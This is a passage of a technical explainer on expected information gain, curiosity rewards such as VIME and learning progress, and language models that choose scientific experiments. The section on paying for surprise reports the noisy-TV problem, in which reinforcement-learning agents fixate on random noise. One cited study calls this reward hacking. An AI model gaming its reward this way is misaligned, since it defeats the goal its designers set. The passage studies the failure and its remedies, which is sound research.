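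In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) derived the measure from Claude Shannon's work on information and applied it to experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Statisticians have since built the field of Bayesian experimental design on it. In *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, a review of the field, Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) list successes in psychology, physics, neuroscience and engineering, but describe its use so far as fairly modest, partly because the calculations are so demanding. They also remark that nobody would need to run an experiment whose outcome they could already predict exactly.

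### Two formulas for the same quantity

Expected information gain is the average fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs about the hypothesis $\theta$:

$$\text{EIG}(d) = H(p(\theta)) - \sum_y p(y \mid d)\, H(p(\theta \mid y, d)).$$

Here $H(p(\theta))$ is the agent's uncertainty before experiment $d$, and the sum is the uncertainty it expects to have afterwards, averaged over the possible results. An agent can also calculate the gain from its uncertainty about the result:

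$$\text{EIG}(d) = H(p(y \mid d)) - \sum_\theta p(\theta)\, H(p(y \mid \theta, d)).$$

In this version, $H(p(y \mid d))$ is the entropy of the predictive distribution, and the sum is how uncertain the agent would still be about the result if it knew the hypothesis.

Loredo's proof in *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* starts from an agent that is uncertain about both the hypothesis and the result. Its total uncertainty is its uncertainty about the hypothesis plus the uncertainty about the result that would remain if it knew the hypothesis. The total is also its uncertainty about the result plus the uncertainty about the hypothesis that would remain if it knew the result. Setting these sums equal and rearranging gives the two formulas.

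The expected information gain from the device's partial switch can be calculated in two ways. The first uses the agent's uncertainty about the rule, which starts at 1 bit. If the lamp lights, which has a 70% chance, 0.940 bits remain, and if it stays dark, 0.650 bits remain. The average is 0.853 bits, so the gain is 0.147 bits. The second uses the agent's uncertainty about the lamp, which starts at 0.881 bits. It would be 0.469 bits if the agent knew that rule A applied and 1 bit if it knew that rule B did, an average of 0.734 bits. The difference is again 0.147 bits.

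These numbers depend on the agent's beliefs. The deciding switch provides 1 bit to an agent that assigns each rule a 50% probability, but only 0.29 bits to one that is 95% sure of rule A. Lindley also compared some pairs of experiments without using a prior. For example, the deciding switch is at least as informative as the partial switch for any prior, because it always reveals the rule.

An older approach to choosing experiments uses Fisher information, which measures how sensitively the probability of the data depends on the unknown quantity. Rainforth and colleagues object that Fisher information usually depends on the quantity's true value, so an experimenter has to guess that value to choose the experiment. Expected information gain avoids this by averaging over all the values the experimenter considers possible.

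### Comparison with the prediction reward

Expected information gain is the entropy of an experiment's result minus the entropy that would remain, on average, if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. It therefore increases with uncertainty about the result, whereas an honest agent's expected log score decreases with it. Subtracting the remaining entropy keeps an experiment from ranking highly just because its result is noisy.

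| Switch | Expected log score | Entropy of the result | Entropy if the rule were known | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Deciding | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Partial | −0.881 | 0.881 | 0.734 | 0.147 |

The expected information gain also equals the expected log score of a forecaster who knows the rule minus the agent's expected log score. On the coin switch, both would expect to score −1, so the gain is zero and the agent has nothing to learn about the rule. On the deciding switch, the forecaster would score 0 and the agent −1, so the gain is one bit.

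In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) describe the gain as the expected improvement in the log score of an experimenter's forecast of the hypothesis $\theta$ from before the experiment to after it. If the designer knows the true rule, as in a simulation, they can pay the agent the actual improvement. Suppose rule A applies and the agent presses the partial switch. If the lamp lights, the agent's belief in rule A strengthens and it earns 0.36 bits. If the lamp stays dark, that belief weakens and the agent loses 1.58 bits. The average payment over both rules and both results is 0.147 bits. In a real laboratory nobody knows the true rule, so the designer has to trust the model that supplies the probabilities.

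### When the most uncertain result is the best choice

If every experiment is equally noisy, their results would be equally uncertain once the true hypothesis was known, so the experiment with the most uncertain result now has the highest expected information gain. Choosing that experiment is called maximum entropy design. The textbook chapter *Model-based Design for GPs* credits Shewry and Wynn with introducing it for spatial models in 1987. *Maximum entropy sampling and optimal Bayesian experimental design* (Sebastiani and Wynn, 2000) showed that it agrees with the usual Bayesian criterion under conditions that many regression models meet.

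Suppose the device had only the known and deciding switches, and a loose wire reversed the lamp on 10% of presses. The entropy of the result would be 0.469 bits for the known switch and 1 bit for the deciding switch. The loose wire accounts for 0.469 bits in both cases, so the expected information gain would be 0 bits for the known switch and 0.531 bits for the deciding switch. But the known switch would have the higher expected log score. So when noise is equal across experiments, an agent paid by log score picks the least informative experiment available.

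On the original device, where the noise differs between switches, the coin and deciding switches both have an entropy of 1 bit, so an agent that looked only for uncertain results might press the coin switch forever. Loredo gives counts of random events as a real case where looking only for uncertain results can fail, because a stronger signal also makes the count noisier.

Loredo tried the rule on a simulated star that wobbles because a planet orbits it. He began with ten equally noisy measurements of the star's speed and drew 100 possible orbits consistent with them. The predictions from these orbits were most uncertain on day 1,925, so he took the next measurement then. It cut the uncertainty in the planet's orbital period by more than half, and the product of the uncertainties in three properties of the orbit fell by a factor of 5.8. If each uncertainty had shrunk with the square root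 of the number of measurements, as it typically does with random sampling, the eleventh measurement would have reduced the product by a factor of only about 1.15. The simulated data came from the same kind of model that made the predictions, so this tested the method under ideal conditions.

### Estimating the gain by simulation

The device has two rules and two results, so an agent can calculate every gain exactly. When there are many hypotheses but few possible results, a program can draw a sample of hypotheses, find the probability of each result under each hypothesis, and put the averages into the result formula. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) does this for yes-or-no questions.

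If the result could be any number, the program can't list all the possibilities. It has to simulate results and then estimate, with a further simulation for each, how probable that result was. This method, nested Monte Carlo, works as follows:

1. Draw a hypothesis $\theta_n$ from the prior and simulate a result $y_n$ of the experiment under it.
2. Draw $M$ more hypotheses $\theta'_m$ from the prior.
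3. Find the probability of $y_n$ under each of these and take the average. This estimates the probability that the agent would have given to $y_n$ in advance.
4. Divide the probability of $y_n$ under $\theta_n$ by that average, and take the logarithm.
5. Repeat all of this $N$ times and average the logarithms.

$$\text{EIG}(d) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log_2 \frac{p(y_n \mid \theta_n, d)}{\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y_n \mid \theta'_m, d)}$$

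The estimate tends to be too high because, although the average in step 3 is correct in the long run, its logarithm tends to be too low. An underestimate lowers a logarithm by more than an equal overestimate raises it. For the partial switch, the estimate averages 0.317 bits with $M = 1$ and 0.161 bits with $M = 10$, while the true value is 0.147 bits.

Increasing $M$ reduces the bias, but the computation required grows with $N$ times $M$. According to Rainforth and colleagues, the estimator's mean squared error usually can't fall faster than $T^{-2/3}$, where $T$ is the amount of computation. Making the typical error ten times smaller therefore takes about 1,000 times as much computation, compared with 100 times for an ordinary simulation. In 2022, Goda and colleagues published a method that removes the bias and recovers the ordinary rate by combining estimates with different values of $M$.

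Variational methods replace the inner simulation with a learned approximation. For example, a neural network can learn to output a distribution $q(\theta \mid y, d)$ over the hypotheses after seeing a result. The program then averages $\log_2 q(\theta \mid y, d) - \log_2 p(\theta)$ over simulated hypotheses and results. This average can't exceed the true gain, because $q$ can't have a better expected log score than the exact posterior. The shortfall is the average KL divergence between the exact posterior and $q$. The program can therefore improve the network and the choice of experiment together by increasing this average. VIME, a curiosity method for reinforcement learning, uses a related approximation.

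A network can instead learn the predictive distribution of the result, but the estimated gain is then never below the true gain. For example, if the network wrongly predicts that the coin switch will light the lamp 90% of the time, the estimated gain for that switch is 0.737 bits, although the true gain is zero. A program that chose experiments by this estimate would tend to pick those its network predicted worst, so researchers use lower bounds when they search for the best experiment.

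### Planning several experiments

The traditional procedure is to run the experiment with the highest expected gain, update the beliefs, and choose again. The expected gains of the steps add up to the expected gain of the whole sequence, which can't exceed the initial uncertainty. On the device, no sequence of experiments can yield more than 1 bit on average.

Choosing experiments one step at a time can miss good sequences. Suppose the deciding switch is under a locked cover, and turning the key takes one round. Turning the key reveals nothing about the rule, so an agent that looks only one step ahead presses the partial switch instead. Turning the key would still reveal nothing in the next round, so the agent never does it. After two rounds this agent has gained 0.268 bits on average, while one that turned the key and then pressed the deciding switch would have gained the full bit.

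In 2021, Foster and colleagues introduced Deep Adaptive Design, which trains a neural network to choose experiments with the whole sequence in mind. The training takes place in simulation. The program draws a hypothesis $\theta_0$, and the network chooses one experiment after another while the program simulates the results. The program then draws $L$ other hypotheses and calculates how much better the full record $h$ fits $\theta_0$ than it fits the whole set. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, give the formula for the average that training maximizes:

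$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{(L+1)\, p(h \mid \theta_0)}{\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} p(h \mid \theta_\ell)}\right].$$

This average is a lower bound on the total information gain and gets closer to it as $L$ grows. It can't exceed $\log_2(L+1)$, so it is at most 1 bit when the program draws only one other hypothesis, even if the network's experiments yield more information.

After training, the network picks the next experiment almost instantly from the record so far. This makes the method practical for surveys, where a participant won't wait for a long calculation between questions. Rainforth and colleagues report that such networks also chose better experiments than one-step methods, because they plan ahead and avoid the errors of approximate updating. Three of the review's four authors helped develop the method.

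### Which unknown is the target

An agent that maximizes expected information gain seeks information only about the quantity designated $\theta$. Suppose the device had a fifth switch that displayed the device's serial number, one of 1,024 equally likely numbers. The agent would press this switch first if $\theta$ were everything it didn't know about the device, because it would gain 10 bits, but it would gain nothing if $\theta$ were only the device's rule.

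A poorly chosen target can also make noise count as information again. If the target is the result of the next press, knowing the target leaves no uncertainty about that result. The gain is then the full entropy of the result, so the coin switch has a gain of 1 bit.

*On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) compares Lindley's information about a model's parameters with information about a future observation. An agent that wants to predict the result of a later press of the device's partial switch gains 0.147 bits about that result by pressing the deciding switch now, but only 0.025 bits by pressing the partial switch. In active learning, where a program chooses which examples people should label for it, the usual target is the model's parameters. Rainforth and colleagues cite recent work arguing that the target should be the model's future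 predictions, because its users need those predictions.

A designer who wants an agent to predict well can also fix a set of future experiments and make their results the target. An experiment then has value only if it improves those predictions, so the agent gains nothing by repeating one it already understands. The set must cover whatever the designer cares about, because an agent whose target was the known switch would gain nothing from pressing any switch.

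### When every hypothesis is wrong

All these calculations assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Suppose the device follows a rule C, which the agent hasn't considered. Under rule C, the deciding switch always lights the lamp and the partial switch never does. The agent presses the deciding switch, sees a lit lamp and becomes certain of rule A. Every switch now has an expected gain of zero. A few presses of the partial switch would show that something was wrong, since under rule A it lights the lamp 90% of the time, but the agent has no reason to make them.

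A wrong model causes trouble anywhere in statistics, and especially here, because the agent uses the same model to decide which data to collect and to interpret them. Rainforth and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line, where the most informative places to measure are the two ends of the range, whatever the prior. The experimenter therefore never measures the middle, where a curve in the true relationship would show. The paper also cites cases in which the procedure kept selecting almost identical experiments and produced poor data.

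Loredo likewise warned that the method might steer investigators away from experiments they should use to look for departures from the model, such as those where its predictions hardly vary. Pressing the known switch is one such experiment, because both rules predict that the lamp will light. An agent that maximizes information gain would never press it, while an agent paid for predictions would press it constantly and at least notice if the lamp stopped lighting.

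Abdulsamad and colleagues propose planning for the worst case. They treat design as a game against an adversary who sees how the experimenter picks experiments, then chooses the true process from all those within a set distance of the experimenter's model. The experimenter's best response is to give the data less weight by raising each likelihood $p(y \mid \theta, d)$ to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 before updating. The experimenter has to choose $\alpha$ before seeing any data, and a value near 1 expresses trust in the model.

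With $\alpha = 0.5$ on the device, the gain from the partial switch falls from 0.147 to 0.078 bits, and a lit lamp raises the agent's belief in rule A to 57% instead of 64%. But the deciding switch still gives the full bit and makes the agent certain, because rule B gives a lit lamp a probability of zero, and zero raised to any positive power is zero. The repair can therefore help when the model's probabilities are somewhat inaccurate, but it would not lead this agent to discover rule C.

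*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the standard way of updating beliefs with one based on a loss function. In its tests, the new method could match the standard one when the model was correct and tended to do better when the model was wrong. Rainforth and colleagues accept that simple heuristics can be the better choice if nobody can build an accurate model.

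### Experiments for knowledge and experiments for good outcomes

An experiment can be informative without being useful. Suppose an established drug cures 60% of patients, and a new one cures either 10% or 50%, with equal probability. Giving the new drug to one patient yields an expected 0.147 bits of information about its cure rate, the same as the partial switch. But the doctor should prescribe the established drug in either case, so the information can't improve any later prescription, and the patient who took the new drug had a lower chance of being cured.

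The formula also omits the cost of an experiment. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, notes that statisticians usually ignore costs when they choose experiments by information, and that they disagree on what counts as a valid measure of information. Loredo suggests subtracting the cost from the gain, but doesn't specify how to convert money or telescope time into bits.

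*Active Inference with People* (Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison, 2026) distinguishes experiments run for knowledge from those run for good outcomes. In an adaptive test of ability, the examiner picks each question to learn as much as possible about the participant, so information gain is a suitable rule. In adaptive treatment assignment, researchers want patients to recover. But always giving the treatment that currently looks best is a poor strategy, because a better one may remain untried. Researchers must also decide how to weigh the patients in the trial against those who will receive the chosen treatment later.

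Gautheron and colleagues used expected free energy for both kinds of experiment, which adds the value of preferred outcomes to the information gain. They tested it in simulations and with 200 participants. The ability test needed 30% to 40% fewer questions than a fixed design, and the treatment experiment identified the best option up to three times as accurately. They consider the formula a useful shortcut when there is no time to plan ahead, but say that explicit planning generally gives better results. The formula can also account for practical drawbacks, for example by gradually dropping questions that take participants too long to answer.

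## Variational information maximization and other curiosity rewards

An agent trained by reinforcement learning repeats actions that earned high rewards in the past and does not calculate each experiment's expected gain before acting. A designer who wants the agent to seek information therefore has to reward it for information after each action. One way is to base the reward on how much the agent's belief changed when it saw the result, measured as the KL divergence between the new belief and the old one.

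On the device with four switches, the agent receives 1 bit of reward for testing the deciding switch, whether or not the lamp lights. Testing the partial switch yields 0.06 bits if the lamp lights and 0.35 bits if it stays dark, for an average equal to its expected information gain of 0.147 bits. The designer can calculate these rewards without knowing the true rule. But the agent is rewarded even when its belief moves the wrong way. If rule A applies and the partial switch leaves the lamp dark, the agent receives 0.35 bits for becoming more confident in rule B.

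### VIME

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, applied this payment to simulated robots. VIME is short for variational information maximizing exploration. Its hypotheses $\theta$ are the possible weights of a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and the agent's action. After taking action $a$ and reaching state $s'$, the agent receives

$$r' = r + \eta\, D(p(\theta \mid h, a, s') \,\|\, p(\theta \mid h)),$$

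where $r$ is the reward from the task, $h$ is everything the agent has seen and done so far, and $\eta$ sets how much information is worth compared with the task.

No program can calculate the exact posterior over all the weights of such a network. VIME therefore uses a Bayesian neural network, which stores a mean and a standard deviation for each weight instead of a single number. Together they define an approximate belief $q$, and the program pays the KL divergence between the new $q$ and the old one. Training repeats these steps:

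1. The agent acts, and the program stores the action with the states before and after it.
2. The program works out how far this one observation would move $q$, and calculates the KL divergence.
3. It divides the result by the median of recent KL divergences, multiplies it by $\eta$ and adds it to the task reward.
4. After a batch of actions, it trains the network on random samples from its store and updates the policy.

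The division in step 3 keeps the typical bonus the same size however much the network has learned. The policy therefore responds to which observations taught the network more than usual, rather than to the number of bits.

Finding the best new $q$ for every observation would require a separate round of training each time. Houthooft and colleagues take a single step towards it and estimate the KL divergence as

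$$D \approx \frac{\lambda^2}{2} \sum_i \frac{g_i^2}{c_i}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the step size, $g_i$ is the slope of the network's loss on the new observation with respect to parameter $i$, and $c_i$ is the curvature of the KL divergence for that parameter. Because $q$ treats the weights as independent, the program needs only one division per parameter. For the mean of a weight with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the curvature is $1/\sigma_i^2$, so the term in the sum becomes $g_i^2 \sigma_i^2$. The reward is therefore largest when the loss on an observation changes steeply with weights that the network is uncertain about.

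The main tests used tasks that gave the agent a reward of 1 for success and nothing before then. A car had to get out of a valley, a pole had to swing upright, and a running robot had to travel more than five units forward. Each method had 10 training runs, with up to 500 steps per attempt. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached a goal, and agents rewarded for their network's prediction error also did poorly. Agents using VIME reached the goal in most cases.

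VIME also made some progress on a harder task, in which a swimming robot collects apples and avoids bombs. Earlier methods had made no progress on it. If $\eta$ was too high, the agent kept exploring so much that it did worse on the task. Better exploration made no difference on the simple task of balancing a pole.

SimHash, a later method, did about as well as VIME without measuring information. It groups similar states and rewards the agent for reaching groups it has rarely visited. According to *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024), SimHash did worse than VIME with the running robot, about the same with the car and better with the swimming robot. These tasks show that VIME helps an agent find rare rewards, but they give little evidence about whether the agent ends up with a better model of its surroundings.

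### Empowerment

Mohamed and Rezende's *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) has a similar name but a different aim. It also uses a variational bound to estimate an amount of information, in this case the information that the agent's actions carry about a future state. The agent's empowerment is the largest amount it could achieve by choosing its actions well, and it measures how much influence the agent has over what happens next.

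Suppose the designer calculates empowerment from the device's true behaviour, for an agent that presses one switch and then looks at the lamp. Under rule B, empowerment is 1 bit, because the known switch always lights the lamp and the deciding switch never does. Under rule A, it is 0.32 bits, because no switch reliably keeps the lamp dark. Pressing switches doesn't change either number, so empowerment gives the agent no reason to find out which rule applies. Houthooft and colleagues also note that empowerment does not explicitly favour exploration.

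### Paying for surprise

A simpler curiosity reward rewards the agent for surprise, or for the size of its prediction error. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a reward of this kind in 1991. It reverses the sign of the prediction reward and leads to the opposite error. The expected reward for a switch is the entropy of its result, which is 0 for the known switch, 1 for both the coin switch and the deciding switch, and 0.881 for the partial switch.

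The agent therefore avoids the known switch but can't tell the coin switch from the deciding one. If it presses the deciding switch first, it learns the rule and gets no more reward from that switch. It then moves to the coin switch, which gives one bit of reward per press forever.

An information reward would not keep the agent at the coin switch, even if the agent had to learn that the switch is fair. Suppose the agent starts by treating every probability of the lamp lighting as equally likely. The first press then brings an expected 0.28 bits of information about that probability and the eleventh only 0.06 bits, while the surprise stays at about one bit per press.

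Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a screen that shows random images. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of an agent that keeps watching leaves move in a breeze because it can never predict every pixel. The paper's remedy was to make the agent predict only features of the scene that its actions can affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that this stops working if the agent has a remote control for the TV, because its actions then change the picture.

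In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), researchers put such a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently in long runs. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classifies watching the screen as reward hacking, because the agent earns the most reward that way but learns nothing useful.

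In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) measured how much a noisy screen damages the agent's model. Their agent moved around a grid of 900 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid, each cell's pattern never changed, and in the other half it was random on every visit. The agent started on the border, on the random side, and trained a network to predict the pattern in each cell. The table gives the network's average error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps, over five runs.

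| Reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Surprise | 7.11 |
| RND, applied to the pattern | 6.84 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| RND, applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Surprise minus a learned estimate of the noise | 1.86 |
| Surprise minus the true noise | 1.74 |

The surprise-seeking agent's network did no better than one that gave every pixel a 50% chance of being white, which would have an error of 7.07, because the agent had stopped visiting the learnable half within a few thousand steps. RND, the reward for unfamiliar states compared earlier with SMiRL, failed in the same way when it measured familiarity by the pattern, but did fairly well when it used the agent's position, which contained no noise.

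### Learning progress

One remedy is to reward the agent for improving its predictions. Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991 too. In its simplest form, the program measures the error on a result, updates the model once, and measures the error on the same result again:

$$r = e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}.$$

If error is measured as surprise, the deciding switch earns the agent 1 bit, because the agent would have predicted the result with certainty if it had known the rule. The coin switch earns nothing, and the partial switch earns 0.24 bits on average.

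That last figure is too high because the program tests the updated model on the result it just learned from. On a new press of the partial switch, the agent's expected improvement is only 0.025 bits. The same flaw also rewards noise. If the agent doesn't know that the coin switch is fair, the first press raises its probability for the result it just saw from 1/2 to 2/3, which earns 0.42 bits, but its expected improvement on the next press is 0.08 bits.

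In the grid experiment, one-step learning progress did much better than surprise but worse than moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang blame the second measurement. It varies a lot because it comes from a single observation, and it shows how noisy a cell is only once the model has nearly finished learning.

They derived their own reward from the total reduction in error over every place the agent has visited. When they added this up over a whole run without discounting, the intermediate errors cancelled. Each visit then contributed the error at the time of the visit minus the error that the finished model would make there. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate that final error, and the agent receives

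$$r = e_{\text{now}} - e_{\text{final}}.$$

If error on the device is measured by surprise, an agent that will eventually know the rule expects each switch to earn it exactly that switch's information gain. This follows from the second formula in the previous section.

The critic only has to estimate how hard a cell is to predict, not what it will show. In the random half of the grid, its estimates were within 5% of the true noise by step 400. The agent spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43% for random moves. Random moves did so well because the grid was small and had no obstacles. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested the method in larger environments. They also left out rewards that need several models.

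Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, also added a second network, which estimates the error of the previous version of the model. The agent earns that estimate minus the current model's actual error. They prove, for a model with normally distributed noise, that a reward of this form is at least proportional to the information gained and is zero only when the model has learned nothing. This theorem gives only a lower limit, so a step with a higher reward might still have taught the model less, although the paper describes the reward as increasing with information gain. In their experiments, agents using the method explored more of a 3D maze and scored higher in Atari games than agents using competing methods.

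### Disagreement among models

Another remedy is to train several models on the same data and reward the agent with the variance of their predictions $f_i(s, a)$, where $i$ indexes the models. The predictions tend to differ more in places where the models have had little training data. In front of a noisy screen, they all approach the same average image, so the variance shrinks even though each model's error stays high.

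Two models can represent the device's two rules. They make the same prediction for the coin switch and opposite predictions for the deciding switch. The table compares the average payment for a first press under each reward.

| Switch | Surprise | One-step learning progress | Disagreement (variance) | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deciding | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
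| Partial | 0.881 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.147 |

Disagreement ranks the switches in the same order as information gain. The two rewards are equal if the designer measures disagreement by the average KL divergence of each model's prediction from the models' average prediction, instead of by the variance.

The drawback is that the program has to train and run several models. Training the models towards shared targets can also make them agree before they have learned everything they could. In PRIME, described earlier, the variance between the networks was around one ten-millionth, which Furutanpey and Dustdar attribute to this kind of training.

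Furutanpey and Dustdar also trained agents on a standard disagreement reward. These agents learned to find the maze's exit, at their best in every episode, but they caught only 1.72 butterflies per episode, fewer than an agent moving at random. The low count doesn't necessarily mean the curiosity reward failed, since catching butterflies leaves an agent less to be curious about.

### An alarm that may never ring

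It is hard to tell from training experiments whether a reward is bad or the learning algorithm failed to maximize a good one. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, avoided this problem by deriving mathematically what a perfect maximizer of each reward would do. Intrinsic rewards, such as the curiosity rewards above, are rewards that don't come from a task.

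The main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. The agent's first action, to inspect the machine or to play, is permanent. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the machine's display then stays off. If it plays, the display stays on and shows a random colour and a digit that the agent controls. The agent already knows how the display works, and it can hear the alarm in both cases.

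Viteri and colleagues compare the two choices by asking whether the record from one could replace the record from the other. By this standard, inspecting is strictly better. An agent that inspected could produce a realistic record of play by copying what it heard from the alarm and making up the colours at random. An agent that played can't do the reverse, because the alarm might still ring later however long it has been silent, so the agent can only guess what the inspection would have shown.

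Several rewards nevertheless lead the agent to play. They all use discounting, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes, or a fixed number of steps:

- Surprise favours playing under every discount rate, because the random colours keep paying.
- A bonus for rarely seen observations favours playing in any run of at least 64 steps, because the display shows more variety when it is on.
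- Empowerment favours playing under every discount rate, because the agent can control the digit.

In a separate three-state example, an agent rewarded for the variety of states it visits also chooses a random move over an informative test.

An agent rewarded for information gain chooses to inspect. Viteri and colleagues assign a 50% probability to an alarm that never rings, 25% to one that rings at the first opportunity, 12.5% to one that rings at the second, and so on. This distribution has an entropy of 2 bits. An agent that inspects gains 1 bit immediately, and its expected total is 1.5 bits after the first opportunity for the alarm to ring and 1.75 after the second. An agent that plays has 0, 0.81 and 1.30 bits at the same points. The inspecting agent is ahead at every finite time, so any discounting favours inspecting. The same holds for the Brier gain, which is the sum of the squared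 changes in the probability of each possible delay.

Without discounting, the advantage disappears. Over unlimited time, both agents have an expected total of 2 bits and a Brier gain of 2/3, so neither reward gives a reason to inspect. The agent that plays becomes ever more confident that a silent alarm will never ring, and its average uncertainty falls towards zero. The alarm could still ring later and prove the agent wrong, but such cases add almost nothing to the average because their prior probability is so small.

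### Many small changes in belief

Two other rewards also lead the agent to inspect the alarm. One is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the possible worlds. The other, the Hellinger reward, is the sum of the squared changes in the square roots of those probabilities. Viteri and colleagues found a case in which both rewards fail.

The unknown is a string of four bits, so there are sixteen equally likely worlds. One action reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals three, one after another, and never the fourth. The table gives the undiscounted totals.

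| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier gain | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute change | 1.88 | 3 |

Each bit rules out half of the remaining worlds and doubles the probability of the rest. The absolute changes in probability add up to 1, whether sixteen worlds remained or two. The reward for a single step cannot exceed 2, however much the agent learns from it. An agent given this reward does better by learning slowly, even if it misses something. An agent maximizing either of the two rewards prefers the three bits whenever the discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps with each step of delay, is at least 0.9.

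Information gain and the Brier gain avoid this because each step's expected payment equals the rise in a single measure of how concentrated the belief is. The intermediate values cancel, so the undiscounted total depends only on the initial and final beliefs.

### When the total is enough

Viteri and colleagues prove that the undiscounted total does reward better exploration when there are finitely many possible worlds, each with positive prior probability, and the agent has finitely many actions and observations. If one policy's record can replace another's but not the reverse, the first policy has strictly higher total information gain and total Brier gain. The proof relies on the least likely world having some positive probability $a$, so that an average error of $\varepsilon$ implies an error of at most $\varepsilon / a$ in any single world. The alarm has infinitely many possible delays,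 so the probabilities of its possible worlds have no positive lower limit.

The device has only two rules, so the theorem applies to it. But an agent that presses the partial switch forever gains 1 bit in total, the same as one that presses the deciding switch, because it eventually becomes almost certain of the rule. Both count as complete exploration under the theorem, which has no deadline. A designer who wants the agent to choose the deciding switch first still needs discounting or a limit on the number of rounds.

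Complete exploration may also be impossible. If the first action can reveal only one of two unknown bits and nothing later reveals the other, no reward can make the agent learn both.

These results apply to policies that exactly maximize reward, and Viteri and colleagues did not train any agents. A real agent may never find such a policy. It may also inspect the alarm a few times while trying out actions in training, and learn from that, even if its final policy never inspects it. The calculations also assume that the agent knows all the possible worlds and updates its beliefs exactly. VIME's network does neither, and its small approximate updates may not add up to the information it has gained.

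## Language-model agents that choose experiments for information

A designer can ask a language model to choose informative experiments. The best language models then choose better than simple automatic designs, but a program that calculates expected information gain from a good model of the experiment does better still. Researchers have also used the calculated gain as a training reward. Both uses of the calculation require probabilities for the hypotheses, and language models are not always a good source of them.

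### Asking a model to choose

Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested ten language models on 200 simulated chemical reactions. In each reaction, a catalyst turns a starting substance, the substrate, into a product, and the agent has to find out which of 20 known mechanisms is at work. In some of them the catalyst needs activating first, and in others it gradually stops working. One round goes like this:

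1. The agent sets the starting amounts of substrate, product and catalyst.
2. A simulator returns six noisy measurements of substrate and product over time.
3. A program fits all 20 mechanisms to the data so far and tells the agent how well each one fits.

After five rounds, an agent succeeds if the true mechanism fits the data best. The fitting program does most of the weighing of evidence, so the results mainly show how well the agents choose experiments.

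Kuroki and colleagues compared the agents with three automatic designs. Latin hypercube sampling fixes five experiments in advance and spreads them evenly over the possible conditions. Bayesian optimization uses earlier rounds to predict which conditions tend to leave little uncertainty, but it has no information about how the mechanisms work. The third design estimates expected information gain by simulating what each fitted mechanism would produce under many possible conditions. The estimate is approximate because it treats the fitted reaction rates as exact.

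The information-gain design had the highest accuracy. Of the two simpler designs, Latin hypercube sampling did better than Bayesian optimization. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 beat both simpler designs. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 did about as well as Latin hypercube sampling, four other models were closer to Bayesian optimization, and Qwen3-32B did worse than both. Most of the models therefore gained no clear advantage from knowing the candidate mechanisms.

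The researchers had two language models grade the agents' written reasoning. Almost every agent could identify which mechanisms still fitted the data, but the weaker ones often failed to use this to design a useful experiment. In one case, two agents had narrowed the options to the same few mechanisms. One proposed running the reaction with very little substrate, which should stall one of those mechanisms but not two of the others. The other proposed adding product at the start, which had little to do with the difference it had just described.

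Across the ten models, grades for experiment design correlated strongly with accuracy (rank correlation 0.92), although one of two human experts agreed only moderately with the grades. Spelling out the reasoning steps in the instructions raised the grades for predicting results in all nine models tested, but accuracy changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

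### Calculating the gain from stated beliefs

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested newer models on published biology data. A typical hypothesis is that a particular drug raises the activity of a particular gene in one cancer cell line. The agent sees descriptions of 16 related experiments, such as tests of the same drug on other cells, and chooses which results to reveal, one at a time. The test covered 512 hypotheses in each of three areas: the effects of drugs on genes, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and links between genetic variants and human traits.

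Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, but their stated probabilities scored no better than always answering 50%. The researchers therefore trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with proper scoring rules on 96,000 examples and called the result Ibis0. They trained a second copy to write plausible results for an experiment. To calculate the expected gain of a candidate experiment, the program takes these steps:

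1. Ibis0 states the probability $w$ that the experiment will support the narrower hypothesis it directly tests.
2. The simulator writes one supportive result and one unsupportive result.
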